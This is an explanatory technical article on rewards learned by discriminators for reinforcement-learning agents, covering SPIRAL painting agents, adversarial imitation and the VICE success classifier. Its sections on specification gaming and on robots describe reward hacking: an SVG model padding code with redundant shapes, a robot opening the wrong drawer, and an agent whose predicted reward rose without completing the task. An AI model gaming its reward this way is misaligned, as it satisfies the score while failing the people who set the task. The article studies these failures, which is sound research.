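# Rewards learned from images by adversarial training, and the unintended solutions they can produce

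## How an image discriminator becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a reward (a number that scores the result), and adjusts toward whatever raised the reward. Usually a person writes the rule for computing it. When the result is an image, a second neural network, called a discriminator, can compute the reward instead. The discriminator learns to tell real images from the ones the program makes. The more often it classifies the program's images as real, the higher the program's reward.

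*Learning to write programs that generate images* (Eslami, Kulkarni and Vinyals, 2018) describes an agent, SPIRAL, that places strokes on a digital canvas and sets the brush's size, pressure and colour. At first its strokes are random. A discriminator learns to predict whether a picture came from the agent or from a set of real photographs, and the agent gets more reward when the discriminator rates its picture as more likely to be real. Nobody scores the paintings or specifies what a good one looks like. Both networks keep training, so the standard for reward changes as the paintings do.

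The network that picks the strokes is called the policy. Given the current state (here, the canvas so far), it assigns a probability to every possible action (here, a brush command). A reward is the number the agent receives after an action. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, one complete run from blank canvas to finished picture. Many systems give later rewards slightly less weight in that sum. The painting agent's main reward comes only after the last stroke, so its return is essentially the discriminator's score for the finished picture.

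Policy-gradient learning is the standard way to raise the return. The policy paints many pictures by sampling from its own probabilities. Training then makes the commands behind better-than-expected pictures more likely, and the commands behind worse ones less likely. In symbols, the policy's weights move in the direction

sum over steps t of ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) × (R_t − b(s_t)),

where π(a_t | s_t) is the probability the policy gave to action a_t in state s_t, R_t is the return that followed, and b(s_t) is an estimate of the return to expect from that state. The formula uses the value of the return and nothing about how the return came about.

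### The trouble with hand-written image rewards

The obvious way to reward an agent for copying a picture is to give it more reward for a smaller pixel distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between the two images' pixels. *Synthesizing Programs for Images using Reinforced Adversarial Learning* (Ganin, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018), the technical paper on the painting agent, shows the problem with this reward in a toy case where each image contains one solid circle and the goal is to match the position of a target circle. When the two circles don't overlap, the pixel distance is the same however far apart they are, so it doesn't indicate which way to move. The output of a network trained to judge whether two images match did change with the circle's position, in a way that could guide it toward the target.

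The same flatness appears in control tasks. *Self-supervised Learning of Image Embedding for Continuous Control* (2019) plots the pixel distance to a goal image along a successful run. The distance stays at one noisy level until the agent is nearly at the goal, and it never reaches zero because the images never match exactly. At close range, pixel distance has the opposite fault. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *RefineSVG*, call it overly sensitive to small shifts that do not affect how good a picture looks. Warde-Farley, Van de Wiele and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Control through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards*, doubt that visual similarity can work as a goal in complex real settings, where objects vary in appearance and much of the scene is irrelevant to the goal.

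*Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (2018) found pixel distance a reasonable measure for arranging a simulated rope against a fixed background, but a poor one on real images with new objects. Even in the rope task, a learned classifier left the rope about half as far from the goal shape (a median distance of 0.27, compared with 0.54 for pixel distance).

Designers can also correct a flaw in a fixed reward by adding a term to it. Liu and colleagues train a model to write SVG, a text format that describes a drawing as a list of shapes. Their reward combines pixel error, similarity in the features of a pretrained vision network, and a term for code length. They added the last term because the model, during training, tended to add redundant shapes that lengthened the code without improving the picture. Rewards of this kind can work well if the model is already competent.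 In *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used such training to cut the pixel error of a model already trained on SVG from 8.60 to 4.42. When they started from a general-purpose model, the error fell only to 14.23. Even so, they report several cases in which the model raised its reward without improving the drawing.

### The adversarial objective

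The alternative goes back to Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, who trained an image generator against a discriminator. Write D(x) for the probability, according to the discriminator, that image x is real. Write p_data(x) for how common x is among the real images (the target distribution) and p_agent(x) for how common it is among the generator's. The two networks pull in opposite directions on one quantity:

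V = (average of log D(x) over real images) + (average of log(1 − D(x)) over the agent's images).

Training the discriminator raises V by pushing D toward 1 on real images and toward 0 on the agent's images, while training the generator lowers V.

Now hold the generator still and ask for the best possible discriminator. Each image x contributes p_data(x) log D(x) + p_agent(x) log(1 − D(x)) to V, and these contributions can be maximised one at a time. Setting the derivative to zero gives p_data(x)/D(x) = p_agent(x)/(1 − D(x)), and therefore

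D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_agent(x)).

*The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026), a mathematical primer, describes this as a local density ratio. D is near 1 where real images dominate, near 0 where generated ones do, and one half where the two are equally common. Because D doesn't measure a picture's quality, a perfectly good picture gets a low D if the agent makes it far more often than it occurs in the data.

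Substituting the best discriminator into V gives −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the distributions of real and generated images differ and is zero only when they are identical. The generator therefore does best by reproducing the real images in their real proportions. The proof assumes that the networks have unlimited capacity and that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step. In practice, Goodfellow and colleagues alternated single updates of the two networks. They warned that the generator may collapse onto a few outputs, now called mode collapse, if it is trained too far without updating the discriminator.

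### From a probability to a payment

Goodfellow's generator needs no reward. It outputs pixels directly, so backpropagation can compute how each pixel should change to raise D, and from that how each weight in the generator should change. This requires every step from the weights to the image to be differentiable.

A paint program breaks the chain. It takes in commands and returns a bitmap, and it supplies no derivative of the one with respect to the other. Rodriguez and colleagues point to a second break: some renderers are differentiable, but a model that writes its drawing as a string of discrete symbols has to sample each symbol, and gradients do not pass through the sampling. A robot has the same difficulty with the physical world, which supplies no derivative of the camera image with respect to a motor command. (A painting system can still use a discriminator without any reinforcement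 learning. *Look, Compare and Draw* (2026), on automatic oil painting, makes the discriminator's score one term of the network's loss, beside pixel and stroke terms.)

Policy gradients get past the break because they need only a number. The generator's share of V is the average of log(1 − D), which it tries to make small. Flip the sign and the result is something to maximise:

r(x) = −log(1 − D(x)).

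This reward is zero when the discriminator is certain the image is the agent's, and it grows without limit as D approaches 1.

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, took this step for imitation. Their "real" examples are not images but pairs of states and actions, recorded while an expert policy performs a task. The method repeats a short loop:

1. Run the current policy and record what it does.
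2. Update the discriminator to separate those records from the expert's.
3. Take a small policy step that lowers the cost the updated discriminator assigns.

Their labels are the reverse of Goodfellow's. Their D is the probability that a sample came from the agent, and they minimise log D. In Goodfellow's labelling, this is the same as maximising −log(1 − D), which is how *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) writes the reward.

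Ho and Ermon tested the method on nine simulated control tasks. On most of the harder ones it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, and on a three-dimensional humanoid it equalled the expert with every amount of data they tried. Behavioural cloning, which learns to predict the expert's action in each state, never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance on the humanoid, though it needed less data than the adversarial method on a simple reaching task. However, the adversarial method needed about as many trials in the simulator as it had taken to train the expert on the true reward.

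The form of the reward also matters. Kostrikov and colleagues observe that −log(1 − D) is never negative, so when an episode ends on completion of the task, an agent can collect more reward by circling near the expert's states than by finishing. This problem does not arise in SPIRAL, because its episodes have a fixed number of steps and the discriminator score comes only at the end. SPIRAL also uses a Wasserstein discriminator, because Ganin and colleagues found the original objective hard to optimise. This discriminator learns to score real images above the agent's without converting the score into a probability.

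### A worked example

Substituting the best discriminator into the reward gives r = log(1 + p_data/p_agent). The reward is high for images of a kind that the agent produces less often than they appear in the data.

Suppose there are only two types of image, A and B. The data are 0.8 type A and 0.2 type B, while the agent starts by making 0.2 type A and 0.8 type B. The table gives the best discriminator's outputs and the rewards, computed with natural logarithms, for this starting state and two later states of the agent.

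| Agent's output (A, B) | D(A) | D(B) | Reward for A | Reward for B | Agent's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 1.0, 0.0 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.59 | unbounded | 0.59 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

At the start, the reward for A is seven times the reward for B. If the discriminator stopped learning at that point, the agent would do best by making only A, for a reward of 1.61 each time. But if the agent switched entirely to A and the discriminator then learned from the new mix, D(A) would fall to 0.44 and the reward for A to 0.59. B's reward would then be higher than A's. It would be unbounded with an ideal discriminator, but large and finite with a real network, which stops short of D = 1. The two rewards are equal only when the agent's proportions match the data, and the agent then gains nothing by changing the mix.

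The last column shows why this arrangement can work. Against the best discriminator, the agent's average reward is at most log 2, about 0.69, and reaches that maximum only with a perfect match. But the reward for a single picture of type A fell from 1.61 when the agent was poor to 0.69 once it was perfect. Unlike a fixed reward, an adversarial reward for the same picture changes as the agent changes, so a reward curve from this sort of training does not measure how good the pictures are.

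### What "unsupervised" leaves out

Ganin and colleagues call their training unsupervised, which is true in the sense that no one labels the images, demonstrates the strokes or supplies a score. The agent learns to draw digits using only pictures of finished digits.

People still make many of the decisions. They pick the dataset, which determines what counts as real: handwritten digits in one experiment, celebrity headshots in another. They pick the renderer and its controls, in this case brush positions on a 32 × 32 grid and ten levels of pressure. They set the length of an episode (20 steps for the faces), the size of the images and the design of both networks, and they add penalties. For digits, Ganin and colleagues gave the agent a small penalty for each new continuous run of strokes, to encourage drawing in one motion, and another penalty for leaving no visible mark. For faces, they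 penalised a difference in overall colour between the painting and its target. This helped slightly, but they say it was not necessary.

These choices matter when judging whether the agent did what its designers wanted. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, count the training environment and any auxiliary rewards as part of the task's specification, along with the main reward, and note that a learned reward can be wrong just as a written one can. They define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the outcome its designer intended. In their example, an agent rewarded for the height of a red block's bottom face flips the block over instead of stacking it. Reward hacking is specification gaming by a system trained on a reward, where the reward rises while true quality stalls or falls. Reward misspecification is the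 underlying mismatch. According to Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, it occurs wherever the training reward fails to rank outcomes as the designer would. It can exist before any agent has exploited it.

Surprise alone does not show that something has gone wrong. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes from machine learning, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that the same optimisation process produces both breakthroughs and exploits. This leaves room for three positions on adversarial rewards. The first is that a discriminator lets an agent find good solutions that a hand-written reward would have missed. The second is that retraining the discriminator on the agent's latest output closes loopholes, because once the discriminator learns to recognise a trick, it stops rewarding it. The third is that the discriminator creates new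 loopholes, because any difference between the two sets of images can affect the reward, even if it is unrelated to the task.

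## The case for letting the discriminator find the solution: painting agents

Ganin and colleagues gave the most direct evidence that an adversarial reward can lead agents to solutions they miss with a hand-written one. They trained SPIRAL agents to copy a target picture, rewarding some for low pixel error and others for the discriminator's score. On all four datasets, the agents rewarded with the discriminator's score ended with lower pixel error than those rewarded for low pixel error. A year later, Mellor, Park and colleagues (2019) reported in *Unsupervised Doodling and Painting with Improved SPIRAL* that some of their agents drew faces the way a child might, with a circle for the head, dots for the eyes and a line each for the nose and mouth, even though their training data contained only photographs.

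Both systems worked on images of 64 × 64 pixels, and later painting programs copy pictures far more accurately. The two older systems still make the best case for the method, because the discriminator supplied nearly all of the reward and the results surprised their builders.

### How SPIRAL paints a picture

SPIRAL's policy is a recurrent network, which means that it carries a memory from one step to the next. At each of 20 steps it takes in the canvas and its own last command, and outputs a new command with eight parts:

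- the end point of the stroke and a control point that bends it, both on the 32 × 32 grid;
- the pressure and the size of the brush;
- the amounts of red, green and blue, with 20 levels of each;
- a switch between painting the stroke and moving the brush without painting.

The network chooses these parts one after another, so each choice can depend on the ones before it. An open-source paint program then draws the stroke from the brush's current position l to the end point e, bending it toward the control point c:

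p(τ) = (1 − τ)² l + 2(1 − τ)τ c + τ² e, with τ running from 0 to 1.

The discriminator scores the picture after the last step. Its training minimises

L_D = −(average of D over real images) + (average of D over the agent's images) + R.

The term R penalises scores that change too steeply between similar images. Without it, the discriminator could keep lowering its loss indefinitely just by scaling up all its scores.

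The agent's reward is zero for the first 19 steps and D(finished picture) at the twentieth. The policy learns by the policy-gradient formula, and a learned predictor, the critic, supplies b(s). This setup is called actor-critic. Ganin and colleagues also added a term that varies the policy's choices so that it keeps exploring.

A Wasserstein discriminator works best when it gets more updates than the generator, but pictures are slow to make because each one takes many calls to the paint program. Ganin and colleagues therefore ran up to 64 copies of the policy in parallel and kept the last 20 batches of finished pictures in a replay buffer, so that they could update the discriminator as often as necessary. Some of those pictures came from slightly older versions of the policy and so didn't exactly reflect the current one, but the system worked well in practice.

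An agent can paint freely or copy a particular target. For copying, the agent and the discriminator both receive the target as an extra input. The discriminator therefore receives pairs of images, where a real pair is two copies of the target and a fake pair is the target and the agent's painting.

### Lower pixel error without a reward for it

The alternative reward in these experiments was the L2 distance between the painting and the target. This is the square root of the pixel distance defined earlier, so the two rank pictures identically. The table shows the results for each dataset.

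| Dataset | Agent rewarded for low L2 distance | Agent rewarded by the discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Failed unless the reward also included hand-set stroke penalties | Learned faster and ended with lower L2 error |
| Omniglot (characters from 50 alphabets) | Never learned to copy well | Made convincing copies |
| CelebA (celebrity faces) | Improved somewhat on random strokes, then got stuck | Made blurry faces with the right position, background and hair colour |
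| 3D scenes (up to five simple objects) | Did not solve the task | Made near-perfect copies of scenes outside its training data |

The 3D scenes are the cleanest comparison because neither agent had any auxiliary reward. Each command there sets an object's shape, size, colour and position, changes the last object, or does nothing. There are 589,824 possible commands per step and about 10^115 possible sequences of 20, though many of them produce the same scene. Ganin and colleagues also tried a standard random search, which alters one object at a time and tends to keep changes that reduce pixel error. It had not solved the task after thousands of attempts per image, while the trained agent needed only one pass.

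The agents had also learned something more general than a set of memorised pictures. The Omniglot agent copied line drawings unlike anything in its training set almost as well as it copied new Omniglot characters. On MNIST, an agent that never saw the canvas while painting still produced sensible digits. Eslami and colleagues passed an agent's brush movements to a real robot arm, which painted a close but imperfect copy.

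### Why L2 distance made a worse reward

The theory does not obviously predict this result. When the task is to copy a single target t, the Wasserstein distance between the agent's images and the data is just the average L2 distance from the paintings to t. One discriminator that attains this optimum is

D(x) = −‖x − t‖.

One optimal discriminator gives the target a score of 0 and gives each painting the negative of its L2 distance from the target. (The appendix to Ganin and colleagues' paper omits the minus sign, which contradicts the paper's loss function.) So a reward for low L2 distance is already an optimal discriminator, and learning one seems to add nothing.

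However, the L2 discriminator is only one of many optimal discriminators. For example, if images have two pixels, the target is (0, 0) and the agent currently paints (10, 0), the L2 discriminator scores the target 0 and the painting −10. A discriminator that returns minus the value of the first pixel gives the same scores, and its score never changes faster than the image does, so it is equally optimal. But the two discriminators can score other images differently. The image (8, 6) is also at distance 10 from the target, so L2 scores it −10, the same as the current painting, while the alternative scores it −8.

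L2 therefore doesn't reward the agent for moving between pictures at the same distance from the target, even if one is much closer in meaning. A misplaced digit and a grey smear can have the same pixel error. Another optimal discriminator can score such pictures differently and direct the search toward a more promising region, much as the learned score did in the experiment with the circles. Ganin and colleagues add that real training never reaches the exact optimum.

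This argument shows that a discriminator can separate images that L2 treats alike, but not that it will score the better ones higher. The alternative in the example ignores the second pixel, which would be a bad mistake if that pixel mattered. For SPIRAL, the experiment settled whether the discriminator would score better images higher.

The discriminator's reward also beat an L2 reward when learning was easier than in SPIRAL, which gave its agent one reward at the end of 20 steps and no gradient through the paint program. In *Learning to Paint With Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Heng and Zhou (2019) rewarded the agent throughout the painting and trained a neural network to imitate the paint program, so gradients could flow from the canvas back to the strokes. With 200 strokes per face, an agent trained with the discriminator's reward still reached a lower L2 error on test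 images than one trained with an L2 reward. With 20 opaque strokes, their L2 error was a third of SPIRAL's, so SPIRAL's results were far from the best possible with that many strokes.

The discriminator's advantage may also come from something other than what it learns from real images. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Stroke-based Neural Painting and Stylization with Dynamically Predicted Painting Region*, trained a painter on pixel error plus a discriminator's score. With 1,000 strokes per image, its L2 error was 0.0068. When they removed the discriminator, the painter repeated the same big strokes and the error rose to 0.0241. When they put the discriminator back but gave it random noise in place of real images, the error was 0.0072, almost as low as with real ones.

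Hu and colleagues conclude that their discriminator mainly discouraged repetition, because it had been trained on the painter's earlier canvases and gave low scores to anything similar. This can't fully explain the discriminator's role in SPIRAL. Hu and colleagues' painter could learn without real images in the discriminator because a separate pixel loss already tied it to the target, and most of SPIRAL's agents had no such loss. But the finding does mean that lower L2 error alone is not evidence that a discriminator has learned what makes a picture good, since the discriminator may only have kept the painter from getting stuck.

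### What SPIRAL++ changed

When painting faces, SPIRAL wasted many of its strokes from the first half of an episode by completely covering them in the second half. Ganin and colleagues suspected that a single reward at the end gave the agent too little indication of which strokes had helped.

Mellor and colleagues addressed this by scoring the canvas after every step and paying the agent for the change:

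r_t = D(canvas now) − D(canvas before).

Suppose the blank canvas scores 0.1 and the canvas scores 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6 after three successive strokes. The rewards are then 0.2, −0.1 and 0.4, which add up to 0.5, the final score minus the score of the blank canvas. Because the intermediate scores cancel, an agent that values all rewards equally has the same goal as before but gets feedback sooner.

The cancellation fails when later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ, a reward that arrives k steps later counts for γ^k of its value. The table shows the return from each stroke onward.

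| | Stroke 1 | Stroke 2 | Stroke 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score after the stroke | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Reward | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Return with γ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Return with γ = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Return with γ = 0 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.4 |

The second stroke makes the picture worse but prepares the third. With γ = 1 it is well worth making. Its return is −0.1 + 0.4γ, so it becomes a net loss once γ falls below 0.25. In general, for an episode of T strokes with scores D_0 to D_T, the return from the start is

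−D_0 + (1 − γ)(D_1 + γD_2 + … + γ^(T−2) D_(T−1)) + γ^(T−1) D_T.

The middle term vanishes when γ = 1. A smaller γ makes the agent greedier, because it is also rewarded for each good-looking intermediate canvas and the final picture matters less.

Mellor and colleagues got their best results on long episodes with a discount factor γ between 0 and 0.99, so giving more weight to immediate rewards evidently helped. Even agents with γ = 0, which maximize only the reward for the next stroke, painted good faces. Without the stepwise reward, agents did useful work only in the last 15 to 60 steps, however long the episode. One used 156 of its 199 steps on bright strokes that it later covered, then drew a rough face in the remaining 43. With the stepwise reward, agents made use of episodes of up to 1,000 steps, and the eyes, nose and mouth appeared early.

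SPIRAL++ also returned to Goodfellow's original loss, but with spectral normalisation. This technique rescales each layer of the discriminator so that the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input is 1. Like the term R, it keeps the score from changing too abruptly.

For copying tasks, Mellor and colleagues noticed that SPIRAL's discriminator could detect every fake by checking whether the two images in a pair matched pixel for pixel, because a real pair contained the same image twice. That check is a poor guide for the agent, since a nearly finished portrait fails it just as a blank canvas does. Their complement discriminator instead receives one half of the target, say the left, together with the right half of either the target (a real pair) or the painting (a fake pair). (The paper prints the same pair for both cases, evidently by mistake.) Because the two halves show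 different parts of the picture, the discriminator can't rely on matching pixels and has to judge whether the halves belong together.

In samples made with 20 strokes, agents trained with the complement discriminator matched the target's content more than its pixels. For example, if the person in the photograph smiled widely, the agents painted the mouth open wider. To get this behavior from a hand-written reward, a designer would have had to think of rewarding features such as smiles.

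Finally, Mellor and colleagues trained ten agents at once against one shared discriminator. Together, the agents produced enough fresh paintings for the discriminator to make the replay buffer unnecessary. As in SPIRAL, which had also trained agents in groups, they periodically adjusted the agents' learning settings according to how well each was doing, and this revived agents whose training had collapsed.

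### What the agents painted

With 17 strokes per picture, some agents drew the faces described at the start: an outline, two dots and two lines, often in bright colours that the reward did not specify. Within a single population, one agent made line drawings while another used realistic shading. The two had the same architecture, brush and number of strokes, and differed only in their weights and learning settings. Another agent built faces entirely from arcs that started in the same corner of the canvas. In a paint program that simulates wet paint and individual bristles, agents learned to paint a head of hair in one or two strokes, using the bristle marks as strands.

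Sharing the discriminator probably encouraged this variety, though Mellor and colleagues did nothing explicit to encourage it. As in the earlier worked example, overproduced images receive less reward, and the discriminator trains on the output of all ten agents. A kind of face that one agent produces constantly therefore becomes less rewarding for the other nine.

The oddest results came from agents with the wrong tools. Mellor and colleagues ran three versions of a 20-step task:

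- grey photographs, with a black brush of variable opacity;
- colour photographs, with the same black brush;
- grey photographs, with an opaque black pen.

The first agents could make greys and produced a varied set of faces. The others could not match their data but still often drew recognisable faces. However, they showed severe mode collapse, with each agent painting small variations on a single image.

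These agents learned because their discriminators were not optimal. The discriminators could always tell paintings from photographs with high confidence, as in the other experiments. If no painting resembles the data closely enough to occur in it, p_data is zero for every painting, and an optimal discriminator scores them all at D = 0. A good sketch and a scribble would then earn the same reward, so in theory the agents would learn nothing. Mellor and colleagues found that a sufficiently regularised discriminator still ranks paintings in a useful way, even when it rejects all of them.

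The claim that the photographs set the standard is only partly true, because which black-and-white sketch is nearest to a colour photograph also depends on how the designers built and restrained the discriminator.

A different problem appeared with Omniglot, where SPIRAL++ agents reproduced the characters almost perfectly but with unnatural pen movements. The discriminator received only images, and an image of a letter carries little information about how someone wrote it. To get natural strokes, Mellor and colleagues had to add two penalties to the reward by hand, one for starting a new stroke and one for the length of each stroke. They tuned these by trial and error while looking at the results. After that, most characters came out as plausible sequences of strokes, though the agent sometimes ran out of steps before finishing.

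The results were weaker for subjects other than faces and letters. Mellor and colleagues trained agents on single categories of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of everyday things. The agents got the rough colours right and sometimes the structure, such as the mast of a catamaran or the radial petals of a daisy, but less reliably than with faces. The published samples from these runs are hand-picked. Mellor and colleagues describe their results as mostly qualitative and suggest controlled studies with human judges as a next step. They present their selected agents as examples of what is possible and don't claim that the same settings are necessary or sufficient. The stick-figure faces therefore show that an adversarial reward can lead to this kind of drawing, but not how often it does.

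### How much of the abstraction came from the brush

Mellor and colleagues attribute the abstraction to the limits they placed on the agent. A painter with 17 strokes and a thin brush can't produce a photograph, so anything it paints will be a simplification of some kind. Of the settings they examined, the number of strokes affected the agents' behaviour most. With 400 or 1,000 strokes, the same method moved from doodles toward realism. Changing only the brush and retraining gave a markedly different style. The designers chose both the brush and the number of strokes, so they specified a good deal of the result.

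But they had not specified which simplification to make. Seventeen strokes are also enough to put a few patches of skin and hair colour in the right places, which is roughly how the original SPIRAL painted faces. Two comparisons kept the stroke limit fixed and changed the discriminator. With 19 strokes, agents trained against a discriminator with SPIRAL's gradient penalty painted less detail, while agents trained against one with spectral normalisation painted eyes, noses and mouths. With 20 strokes, agents trained with the complement discriminator made copies closer in content to the target than agents trained with L2 did.

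Most likely, the brush and the stroke limit made the pictures simple, and the discriminator steered the few available strokes toward the features that make a face recognisable. The evidence for the discriminator's contribution is weaker, because it consists of sample images without measurements or human ratings. Faces may also make the method look better than it is, because the portraits are neatly aligned and people readily see a face in two dots and a line.

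### Drawing agents since SPIRAL

Later researchers dropped parts of the method, but its stepwise discriminator reward spread quickly. Huang and colleagues arrived at the same reward independently in 2019. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Generative AI* (2023) describes an agent that makes collages by cutting pieces from other pictures. The agent earns a reward whenever a discriminator rates the result as closer to the target, and it is penalized for every step to limit the number of pieces.

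Other systems kept the discriminator but gave up reinforcement learning. The oil painter in *Look, Compare and Draw* learns from randomly generated strokes and never sees a photograph in training. With 500 strokes per picture, removing the discriminator raised the average pixel error from 0.057 to 0.066 and a measure of perceptual difference from 0.815 to 0.977. The researchers left the discriminator out of the first half of training because they wanted the painter to copy reliably before they risked mode collapse. Training took 10 hours, compared with 50 for Huang and colleagues' agent on the same hardware.

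A third group replaced the discriminator with a fixed reward from a pretrained vision network. *Content Masked Loss* (2020) did this for a painting agent of Huang's type by giving more weight to errors in the parts of the target that such a network responds to most. *Teaching an Agent to Sketch One Part at a Time* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to improve a language model that draws objects part by part from a written description. After each part, the model receives a reward based on how similar its canvas is to a reference sketch at the same stage. The similarity is measured by DreamSim, a pretrained network whose scores match human judgements of likeness better than several older measures do.

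Fixed rewards of this kind avoid the L2 problem differently, by using a pretrained network that already separates images that pixel error treats alike. But they need something to compare with, and for Du and colleagues this was a dataset of sketches with every stroke assigned to a part, whereas SPIRAL needed only finished images. Du and colleagues also added a hand-written term for the number of strokes to their reward, because the training method tends to favour long outputs.

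Later researchers have been lukewarm about the pictures. *Segmentation-Based Parametric Painting* (2023) calls the training methods of SPIRAL and SPIRAL++ notable but their images less defined. *VideoSketcher* (2026), which generates sketches with a video model, says painting agents of this kind mostly handle narrow subjects such as faces and were not built to draw in a meaningful order.

On plain copying, though, a small agent with an adversarial reward has outscored much larger models. In *Paint What You See*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 25 general-purpose models from spring 2026 and earlier to copy pictures stroke by stroke, and scored the results from 0 to 1 on a mix of structure, colour and edges. The best model scored 0.535, about the same as filling the canvas with the target's average colour (0.534). Huang and colleagues' painting policy from 2019 scored 0.665 with a comparable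 number of strokes, and 0.715 with a longer run. Unlike the general-purpose models, it had the advantage of being trained for this one task.

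## The case for training the judge alongside the agent

An unexpected route to a high score can produce a good picture in painting, but in robotics it usually means that the robot has not done its job. Robots often learn from a success classifier, a network trained on example images of a finished task, whose output serves as the reward. In the simplest version, a person trains the classifier once, on images of the finished and the unfinished task, and then freezes its weights. The reward for an image s is usually log p(success | s), where p is the classifier's estimate of the probability of success. The argument for retraining the classifier starts with the problems that arise when it stays frozen.

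### How robots exploit a frozen classifier

A classifier is reliable only on images that resemble its training set, and reinforcement learning takes the robot well beyond that set. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes how the classifier gives some of these unfamiliar states high scores by mistake, and how training then reinforces the actions that led to them. Scores that are too low don't cause this problem, because the policy moves toward high scores.

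How much a robot can exploit a classifier depends on the classifier's negative examples, which are images of failure. Letting the robot move at random is an easy way to collect them, but it rarely produces the unusual arrangements that a trained policy can reach. Singh and colleagues argue that a frozen classifier is safe only if its negatives cover every state, which is rarely practical when the states are camera images.

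Much larger models have the same weakness. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes an agent trained on an assembly task with rewards from a vision-language model, a general-purpose model that takes in images and text. The predicted reward rose during training, but the agent never completed the task.

An agent can also get better at the task while failing in this way more often. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, with rewards from Robometer, a frozen model that scores robot videos. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%, but the share of runs in which the robot failed and opened the upper drawer instead rose by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. When the reward came from the simulator's record of task completion, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6. On a real robot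 arm, the policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 8.3% before that training.

Robometer did score successes slightly above wrong-drawer failures, at 0.64 and 0.61 on average. That small gap couldn't prevent the problem, because the average over all of the starting policy's runs was only 0.32. Many training methods penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point. The best policy under such a penalty multiplies the starting probability of each run τ by

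exp(r(τ)/β),

and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. When β is large, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the overall average, and opening the wrong drawer easily met that condition.

### Using the policy's own states as failures

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, proposed a remedy, VICE for short, that needs no images of failure from the user. The user supplies only examples of the finished task. Training then follows Ho and Ermon's loop for imitation, except that the examples show only the outcome and not how an expert reached it. In each round, the classifier learns to separate the success examples from the states that the current policy has just reached, and VICE labels every one of those states a failure. The success classifier has become a discriminator,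 and the reward is

r = log D − log(1 − D).

With the best possible discriminator, the reward for an image equals log(p_data/p_agent). It is positive for images that are more common among the success examples than among the policy's own images, negative for images that are less common, and zero for images that are equally common in both, where D = 0.5.

Suppose a robot has to push a mug onto a coaster, and its arm can block the camera's view of the coaster. The frozen classifier gives the blocked view a score of 0.9, although no success example shows the coaster blocked. A real network changes its scores gradually, and we can imitate this by treating its earlier training as ten imaginary examples of the blocked view, nine labelled success and one labelled failure. Each time the policy blocks the view, VICE adds a real example labelled failure, so after n times the score falls to 9/(10 + n).

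The calculation is different for a mug on the coaster because the success examples show it too. If every success example does, and the discriminator trains on equal numbers of success examples and policy images, the score is 1/(1 + q), where q is the share of policy images that show a mug on the coaster.

| Image | How often the policy has produced it | Score D | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked view | Never | 0.90 | 2.20 |
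| Blocked view | 10 times | 0.45 | −0.20 |
| Blocked view | 90 times | 0.09 | −2.31 |
| Mug on coaster | In 20% of its images | 0.83 | 1.61 |
| Mug on coaster | In 50% of its images | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Mug on coaster | In all of its images | 0.50 | 0.00 |

As the policy uses the loophole more, the loophole's score falls toward 0. The score for true success stops falling at 0.5, because there is a success label for every failure label. With the frozen classifier, the blocked view would have kept its score of 0.9 throughout training.

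The method's drawback is that it also labels real successes as failures. This does little harm if the examples show every form that success can take, but the method treats a good outcome missing from the examples as it would a loophole. If every example showed a book in the left slot of a shelf, the score of a policy that put the book in the right slot would fall toward 0. Retraining can therefore remove unforeseen good solutions along with unforeseen tricks, which limits how far the advantage claimed for the painting agents applies to VICE.

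A discriminator can memorise a small set of success images and then give low scores to real successes that differ slightly from them. Singh and colleagues say that VICE typically needs many examples to prevent this, sometimes several thousand.

### What VICE achieved in simulation

Fu and colleagues tested VICE on three simulated tasks: moving a point through a maze, walking a four-legged "ant" to a goal 3 metres away, and pushing a cylinder to a target with a robot arm. The maze and pushing tasks used 64 × 64 images as states, while the ant task used joint angles and coordinates.

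The experiments compared VICE with a frozen classifier trained to separate the success examples from states reached by a random policy. They also included agents trained on the true success signal, a reward of 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere. The table gives the average final distance to the goal over five runs, so lower is better.

| Task | Success examples | Frozen classifier | VICE | True success signal |
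|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Ant | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pusher | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

These figures come from a version of the objective that requires success at every step. VICE did about as well with a version that requires success at least once, but with that version the ant trained with the frozen classifier ended an average of 3.93 from the goal, farther away than it started.

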